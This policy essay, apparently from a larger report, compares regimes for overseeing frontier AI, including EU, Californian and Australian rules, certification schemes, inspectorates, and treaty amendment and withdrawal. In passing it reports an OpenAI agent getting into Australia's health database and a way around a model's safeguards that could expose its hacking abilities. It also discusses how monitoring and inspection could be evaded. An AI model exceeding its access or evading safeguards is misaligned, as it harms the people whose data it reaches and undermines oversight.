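The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization publishes its audits of national airline regulators but cannot ground a plane, so national authorities enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short of those standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's safety rating, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its earlier rating in September 2023.

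The system works less well when the regulator that makes the mistake is one that everybody trusts. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and other countries' regulators largely relied on its approval. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Auditors who check whether a country has competent inspectors and sound procedures may learn little about whether those inspectors properly examined a particular aircraft or AI model.

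Shipping has a similar arrangement. The International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can delay or detain ships from countries that fall short. But shipowners can choose which country registers their ships. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. Some registries are careful, but owners of substandard ships can look for a lax one.

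In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke apart off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. Several organisations had checked the ship without keeping it in port, including a private Italian inspection company, which certified it, and the French oil company Total, which accepted it. French courts later convicted both companies.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 and which now has 40 members, sets rules against money laundering. It reviews countries' laws and whether they achieve 11 practical results, so it is harder for a country to pass just by having the right laws. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP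 on average.

The task force is less effective with powerful members. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who really owns companies, but the task force did not put the country on its grey list. Congress then passed a law requiring most companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

An AI certifier would have the same difficulty with the United States, and border controls would help it less. A plane has to land, a ship has to dock and a payment usually has to go through a bank, but anyone with an internet connection can use a model on a foreign server. Certification would probably work best through data centres and chips, which a government can find and seize.

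### What domestic regulators can do

The EU has the broadest legal powers over frontier models. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mostly leaves out models that a company is still developing and has not put on the market.

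California's law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, normally report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it gives the state no right to test a model or stop its release, so for now it relies more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues want California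 to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models only when their developers agree, and it cannot forbid a release. But the federal government can stop a model by other means, as it did in June with an export-control order against Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Amazon had told the Treasury secretary about a way around Fable's safeguards that could expose the model's hacking abilities.

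An emergency requires that kind of speed, but nobody had settled in advance who should decide, what evidence would justify an order, or how the public could judge it afterwards. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that officials should assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. She thinks tests just before a release are likely to be rushed because the company is under pressure to launch. Her proposal would also cover models that a company never releases.

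OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for a more settled system that month, eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that they differ most on who can stop a model. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, but Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic does not want Congress to override state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as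 this plan, and then only on the safety functions the federal law covers.

Australia plans its own AI regulator, prompted by the OpenAI agent that got into its health database. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. The regulator could impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that companies would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

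None of this is law yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has not said when it will introduce the bill. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that legislation for a separate data centre plan is expected in early 2027, and that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft the standards.

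| Authority | What it can require | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, access to a model, safety measures | Yes, within the EU |
| California | A published safety plan and incident reports | No |
| CAISI | Nothing; companies volunteer | No |
| US government, through export controls | Restrictions on access to a model | In practice, as in June 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposed federal system | Tests, outside evaluation, security | Yes |
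| Australia's planned regulator | Outside evaluation, security, incident notices | Not yet clear |

### The network of government institutes

Allied governments already compare ways of testing AI. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes and similar offices. In late 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more accurately. China is not a member.

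In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model, partly to learn why the same test can give different results when different people run it. The American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This work matters because one country can hardly rely on another's test until both know that they would get similar results.

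The network cannot certify a regulator or stop a company, and its members have very different powers at home. The European Commission can fine a developer, while CAISI needs the developer's permission to begin testing. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a model, no agreement obliges its counterparts to act on the result, even if they believed it. Nor does any agreement stop them from demanding another test if CAISI found nothing.

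The network of institutes could do the technical work for a certification scheme, since its members write tests and understand one another's methods. The institutes would then have to grade their colleagues' governments. They might share less about their weaknesses once a bad grade could reduce their country's trade.

### One training run through every layer

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $20 billion rents a data centre near Sydney. It plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 H100s would complete in about 58 days at the rate assumed earlier. It wants to sell the model in the United States, Europe and Australia. Under the rules in force in December 2026, outsiders would have little influence over the run until it ended.

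| Stage | Who checks | Who accepts the result | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company, under its published safety plan | California and the EU receive information but do not approve the run | The company or the data centre's owner |
| During training | The company | No outside authority has to sign off | The company or the data centre's owner |
| Before release | The company, and government institutes if it invites them | The company decides what to do about the results | The company; the Commission, for the EU |
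| After release | Regulators, mostly using the company's reports | Each regulator decides for itself | The Commission, for the EU |

Washington could also intervene at any stage with an emergency order, as it did in June. Australia has authority over buildings and electricity on its territory, but it has not yet passed the law that would give a specialist regulator a reason to visit. The company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model it plans to sell in the EU will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It might give this notice before training starts, but it does not need permission to continue.

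Suppose that the United States, Australia and the EU have joined a certification scheme. Suppose also that the United States and China have agreed to the rule from the training case, under which the company may not exceed 10²⁵ operations until its previous model has passed the biology test.

The American regulator would confirm that the previous model had passed and would license the new run. Australia's regulator would accept the licence because the United States was certified, but would do its own inspection of the data centre. The owner would confirm the licence before letting the company use the chips.

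The common body would check for itself how much computing took place, rather than rely on either regulator's figures. With Australia's permission, the body's inspectors would count the chips near Sydney, test a sample of the jobs and tell China whether the company had kept the rule. Before the model went on sale in Europe, the Commission could accept the American test results or repeat the tests. The United States could stop the run by withdrawing the licence, and Australia could stop it by ordering the data centre to cut off the company. The EU could stop only European sales, and the common body could only report.

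This version would let outsiders act before the model existed. It would also require Australia to admit inspectors for an agreement between two other countries, so Australia would have good reason to ask to help write it.

### If the company refuses

Suppose the same company rejects all outside tests and ignores its own safety plan. Under the current rules, CAISI could do nothing. California could seek $1 million per violation, which this company earns in about 26 minutes. Any industry body the company had joined could expel it. The Commission could fine it up to $600 million or keep the model out of the EU, which might well change the company's mind. But if the company gave up on Europe, the Commission would lose most of its influence. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of the regulatory environment there.

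So only the US government could reliably stop the company, through an improvised order like the one in June. It might not issue one if it wanted the model for its own use.

With certification in place, no data-centre owner in a certified country could legally rent the company the chips. The company could look for an uncertified country, but if export controls had kept new chips out and it found only 20,000 H100s there, the run would take about 290 days instead of 58. That would give investigators more time to find the run and governments more time to press the host country. Afterwards the company could not legally sell the model in certified countries, but that would matter little if it published the weights or used the model only for its own research.

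The hardest case is a company whose government supports its refusal. If the United States dropped the licensing rule, Australia could still close the data centre near Sydney, but the company could move the run to Texas. Australia and the EU would then have to decide whether to withdraw the American certificate and stop buying American AI. Because many of their businesses depend on it, both governments would face great pressure to find that the United States still met the standard. Certification therefore cannot replace a deal between the strongest powers, which need to be able to penalise each other.

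### Gaps and contradictory orders

Even if every regulator does its job, a model can be covered by one jurisdiction's rules but not another's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is well above the EU's threshold but below California's. Better algorithms can also bring an equally capable model below a threshold. The company near Sydney would need algorithms about 2.2 times as efficient to get the same performance from 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. If the computing needed halves every eight months, the pace Carlsmith cites, that would take a little over nine months. The new model would be as dangerous as the one it replaced, but California's definition of a frontier model would not include it.

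Companies can also move to places with weaker regulators, as shipowners do. A data centre is much harder to move than a ship's registration, but a company that rents its computing may only have to upload its code to another data centre. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A certification scheme would leave companies fewer places to go, provided its members were willing to refuse to certify a friendly country.

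More regulators can also mean more repeated testing. If eight authorities each wanted two weeks with a model and took turns, testing would take 16 weeks. Testing at the same time would cut that to two weeks, but eight teams would have access to an unreleased model, and any of them could leak it. Trager and colleagues describe a partial solution used for electrical equipment, in which the International Electrotechnical Commission has its testing bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat a test that another has done.

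Contradictory orders are worse than repeated ones, because a company cannot obey both. The Commission has the right to evaluate a model on sale in Europe, but an American export order could forbid the company to give foreigners access to it. One country might order a company to shut down a model at once while another required it to keep the model running for its hospitals. The American order in June led Anthropic to take its models offline entirely, so customers in allied countries lost access too. Allies could agree in advance that any of them may order a short pause, and that the country where the developer is based must consult the others before ending it. This rule would favour safety over convenience, and some companies would face pauses they did not deserve.

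Incident-reporting rules are easier to reconcile. California allows 15 days in most cases and New York allows 72 hours, so a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. SB 53 also lets California accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule.

### When three checks are worse than one

Layers can also fail because each authority expects another to do the checking. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, much of it suspicious. The Danish and Estonian regulators later each said the other had been responsible for supervising the branch's anti-money-laundering controls. With the training run near Sydney, the American regulator might assume Australia was watching the data centre, while Australia assumed the American licence covered everything important.

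If regulators relax because they rely on one another, this can cancel the benefit of having several checks. Suppose one careful regulator would catch 80% of dangerous models. Three equally careful regulators working independently would together catch 99.2%. But if each relaxed because of the other two and caught only 40%, together they would catch about 78%, slightly fewer than the one careful regulator. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned that adding guards at nuclear sites can have the same effect.

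Giving every layer the power to block a model also means that more safe models will be blocked by mistake. If five regulators each wrongly rejected 5% of safe models, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 23% of safe models would be rejected by at least one of them. Companies could fairly complain, and governments might respond by weakening the tests. It would be better to let several authorities look for problems but make one responsible for the final decision in each market.

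The 737 MAX also shows the value of keeping more than one competent authority. China grounded the plane within a day of the second crash and the EU did so a day later, while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. The FAA grounded it the day after the EU. Regulators that had relied on American approval could stop doing so because they had kept their own experts and legal powers.

AI regulators could keep that ability without repeating every test. Members of a certification scheme could normally accept one another's approvals, but have another member's institute retest one in five, chosen at random after approval. A regulator that approved ten models in a year would have about an 89% chance of at least one being retested. Since it would not know which ones would be chosen, it would have a reason to assess all ten carefully.

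## Who controls the body and how its rules change

For the training run near Sydney, China would rely largely on the common body's assurance that the American company had kept to the limit. Anyone who can cut the body's budget, choose its staff or restrict what they see can therefore influence China's decision without tampering with any chips.

### How members and companies can bend an inspectorate

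In April 2002, the OPCW's members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove José Bustani, its first director-general. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, had accused him of mismanagement and had reportedly threatened to stop paying. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was considering war. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year, but by then his successor was running the organisation.

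A body for AI could be even more vulnerable to a funder withholding money. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first pay for the whole regular budget. If they split it equally, either could halve the budget by not paying. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends capping the share that any one funder or region contributes to an international service that watches for AI escaping human control. With a 10% cap and a reserve equal to six months' spending, a body could cover one missing contribution for five years, whereas the same reserve would last one year if there were two equal funders.

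Governments can also influence a body through the people they lend it. An inspector who is paid by the US or Chinese government, and expects to return to a job there, has reason to please that government. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN commission that inspected Iraq relied mostly on experts lent and paid by governments. The Security Council replaced it in 1999 with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI body that hired its own staff would have to compete with companies that pay some researchers millions of dollars a year.

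Companies have influence because they know most about their own models and control access to them. In October 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and had kept the right to disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. Readers know what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. Rival governments would probably want to be able to check more of an inspectorate's reasoning.

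More access would not by itself make an inspectorate independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines AI evaluations in which African institutions took part. Kenya gained a larger role in designing joint tests, but the paper finds no sign that Kenya could decide what counted as a safety concern there, or run such a test alone. Smaller members of a common body could be in the same position if they supplied inspectors for a programme that the United States and China had designed. The paper recommends that every partner lead part of the work and have the right to publish.

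The body also collects valuable information, and the MIRI draft requires it to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company planning a medium-sized training run would have to disclose its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code on site. The French government would have no equivalent right to American or Chinese records.

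### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed contributions, with a ceiling | A member threatening to stop paying | More countries must pay, and the budget can't grow quickly in an emergency |
| Mixed inspection teams | One country's inspectors hiding a violation | More people who could leak |
| Published methods | Careless or biased checks | Cheats learn what to avoid |
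| Outside audit | The body concealing its own mistakes | Another group sees the secrets |
| Appeal | Wrong findings | Delay |

Inspection teams drawn from different countries are better at preventing cover-ups than leaks. Suppose a team has three inspectors from unconnected countries, each with a 5% chance of secretly working for somebody else. All three would have to be corrupt to hide a violation completely, and the chance of that is one in 8,000. But one corrupt inspector is enough for a leak, and the chance of having at least one is about 14%.

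A body can publish most of its methods safely if it keeps its random selections and current test questions secret. It could release old questions so that outsiders can judge them, but would then have to keep writing new ones.

An auditor also needs independence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a panel to judge whether AI companies can show who has the power to stop their systems. It tests the panel's independence by asking who can remove its members and who pays them. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China can remove the director-general and also pay them. Their Council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, which it can renew once and can end early. A single longer term, with removal only for serious misconduct, would better protect the director-general's independence, but member countries would have to put up with a mediocre director-general for years.

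If a company with 100,000 H100s had to leave them idle during a three-month appeal, the wait would cost it about $440 million at the rental price used earlier. If the company could keep working, it might finish the forbidden run before the judges ruled.

Even with every safeguard in the table, the body could inspect only what its members allowed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the states of most concern can refuse the IAEA's most intrusive inspections because the Additional Protocol is voluntary.

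### How restraint can concentrate power

Of the ways restraint could do more harm than good, Carlsmith worries most that an international regime could give somebody too much power, even if it worked as its founders intended.

He is less worried about domestic regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and many companies can seek its approval. A national AI regulator could likewise approve one company's model while that company's competitors continue their own work separately.

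When governments are rivals, it is harder to separate approving AI from controlling it, because each government would expect an international body to leak its developers' methods. Governments could accept the leaks and share their methods openly, but that would push them towards a single joint project. Or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the others and decide for itself what was safe. Either way, whoever approved new AI would probably also control the most powerful systems.

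Enforcement adds to the problem because the regime would have to hold back great powers with strong commercial and military reasons to continue. Carlsmith therefore expects the regime to be more intrusive than existing international bodies. Monitoring chips might be tolerable, but he is much more frightened by the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms.

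Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a similar drift within the United States. Once security agencies classify important information about AI, outsiders struggle to audit the agencies' decisions, and the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. Leicht wants to spread authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. An international body with secret files on every frontier model could also tell its members that only it knows enough to decide.

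Carlsmith acknowledges that unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or a government. A slowdown would at least give countries time to prepare checks against that.

### Ways to divide the power

Founders could give the jobs of writing rules, verifying, judging and enforcing to different organisations. An inspector who wanted to shut down a company would then need other people to agree. This separation protects members only if different people control the organisations. In the MIRI draft, the same two governments could block inspections, findings and penalties. But real separation would also give a violator's allies more chances to block a case.

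A narrow mandate would limit the damage if one country gained control of the body. For example, the body might be allowed to count chips and operations but not to read code or switch off a data centre. It could then verify a limit on computing but couldn't judge whether a new model was safe, so someone else would have to approve new models. Members might also widen the mandate after a frightening incident and never narrow it again.

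Having several verifiers would make it harder for any one of them to hide or invent a violation. Suppose three bodies each catch 90% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of honest parties. If their errors are unrelated and a finding requires at least two of them to agree, together they would catch about 97% of violations and wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of honest parties. These figures would not hold if all three relied on the same faulty sensor. Three organisations would also hold the inspected parties' secrets.

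An end date would force members to decide whether the body should keep its powers. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expected a limit to expire could spend the final months preparing to expand. Companies and governments would also know when to lobby. The countries that had gained most from the body's powers would probably vote to extend them.

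### A fixed ban or staged approval

A body that could only forbid new AI would see fewer secrets than one that also approved it. Carlsmith still thinks an agreement should include a way to resume development, partly because delay is also dangerous. He assumes that the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove those dangers, another year's delay must reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on whose interests count. He expects safety research to achieve that easily for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

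A fixed ban also becomes harder to maintain as developers outside it catch up. Governments may be more willing to sign if they can see how the restrictions would end.

Under staged approval, a developer must pass a test before each increase in scale. The training case already has one such step, the biology test at 10²⁵ operations. Members could add steps at 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, each with a stricter test. Carlsmith prefers this sort of arrangement to a single pause because the restraints continue at each new level, and members can adjust the standards if an unapproved project is catching up. But one wrong approval could be disastrous.

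Depending on the voting rule, staged approval could become a near-ban or a formality. Suppose each of the five members independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a proposed step. If any member can block it, the step has a 59% chance of going ahead. If blocking it takes three objections, the chance is about 99%. A member might object because a model is dangerous, or because the member's own developers are behind. The MIRI draft makes such disputes more likely by requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any medium-sized run.

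A checker can also delay a model's release without rejecting the model. Leicht expects American security agencies to discover that they can do this by taking longer over their evaluations. A deadline would help, but members would have to decide in advance whether an unfinished test counted as a pass or a failure.

They would also have to decide what should justify relaxing a limit. Finke asks whether a possible condition reflects the real danger, is easy to verify, respects national sovereignty and has worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but is no evidence of safety. A council of experts could assess the danger more directly, though governments might disagree with it about which risks matter most. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety because stronger models might behave differently. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident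 on purpose.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would need the members' approval. If members couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

Five years is a long time to leave a computing limit unchanged, however. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, developers could do as much with the permitted amount after five years as with about 180 times that amount at the start. Progress would probably slow under the agreement, but members would still need to lower the limit during those five years.

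### Rules that change more slowly than AI

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, the length will grow about tenfold in a year, so a rule written for models that can do a day's work would by then have to govern models that can do two weeks' work.

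The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A doubling time 10% longer than 3.6 months would mean roughly eightfold growth in a year, and one 10% shorter would mean roughly thirteenfold growth. These figures give an idea of how far AI might advance while governments were changing a rule, although being able to do tasks ten times as long doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, and an effective limit would slow the trend.

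| Way to change a rule | Assumed time | Growth in task length meanwhile | Who loses the power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment that each member ratifies | One year | Tenfold | Nobody |
| Technical annex changed by vote | Six months | About threefold | Members that lose the vote |
| Threshold set by the body's staff | One week | About 5% | Every member, at least until a review |

Amending a treaty usually takes more than a year. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its board from 35 countries to 43, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. In 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on ozone-damaging chemicals, agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. That amendment took effect just over two years later and binds only countries that accept it. Slow amendment does have the advantage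 of making it hard for a government to weaken a good rule.

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already controls. Members can do so by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and other countries, and the change binds everyone after six months. An AI treaty could put its computing limit in an annex with similar rules. A country that lost the vote would have to obey a limit it had rejected or leave the treaty. The United States and China would probably insist that any majority include them both, which would restore their vetoes.

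Staff could act faster still. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives an example of the problem with a legislature setting a threshold itself. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model that the bill would have missed, because the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold without a new law. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and suggest compensating with narrow powers and political oversight.

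The EU lets the European Commission change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. But the Commission can't change the Act's focus on models instead of companies. Winter and Bullock point out that this focus often leaves it unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

In the MIRI draft, the director-general could change a training limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either could cancel an urgent tightening by doing nothing. Formal amendments would also need only those two governments' agreement, so any other member could be bound by an amendment it had not accepted.

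Members could instead agree in advance to a formula, such as halving the limit every eight months. The eight-month figure is an uncertain estimate, and Carlsmith gives a likely range of five to 14 months. After two years, the formula would have cut the limit to an eighth of its original level. That limit would be about 3.5 times too high if the true figure were five months, and about 2.4 times stricter than necessary if it were 14. An annual vote could correct the formula, and between votes the director-general could be allowed to tighten the limit but not to loosen it.

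### When a member leaves

A government that can't accept a new rule may withdraw. New START required three months' notice, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required six, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. The MIRI draft would require 12 months.

Finke recommends four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to train at the limit and began building a data centre, members would need to be free to respond by the time it was finished. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, he would not include a right to withdraw at all.

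His figure suits a member that needs to leave quickly. But the remaining members need warning, and the notice period may be nearly all the warning they get. At the rate assumed earlier, a country with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit in the training case about three days after its obligations ended.

Governments don't always respect notice periods. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the required three months ended. In January 2003 it said it had to wait only one more day to leave. Many governments have never accepted that withdrawal as valid. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, although the treaty had no rule allowing suspension. An AI treaty could treat refusing inspections for more than a week as notice of withdrawal, so that the other members could begin to prepare.

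The treaty would also have to settle who owns the monitoring equipment. In June 2022, as its nuclear deal was failing, Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency could no longer track how many uranium-enriching centrifuges the country was making. A state leaving an AI agreement could likewise disconnect sensors, or take them apart to learn how to fool similar ones elsewhere. The body could collect its equipment during the notice period, but the other members would then lose sight of the data centres sooner.

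The information the body had already gathered would be harder to deal with. Hashes would be of little use to a rival, but a list of chips and their locations could help a rival plan an attack. The departing state would want the body to delete the list, and the other members would want to keep it to know what the state could do next. Deleting one copy would prove little, as with a trained model. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would already have the list.

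A state that had worked in secret while the others obeyed could also leave with a lead. Suppose the others stopped research on algorithms while it continued at half the usual pace, halving the computing it needed every 16 months. After three years, it could match the others with about a fifth of their computing.

The balance could shift without any cheating. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries accepted the same limit, Chinese developers could catch up while American developers waited, and China could then leave the agreement on roughly equal terms. Carlsmith says an agreement could in principle freeze every country at its current level. But China would have little reason to sign a treaty that kept it behind the United States.
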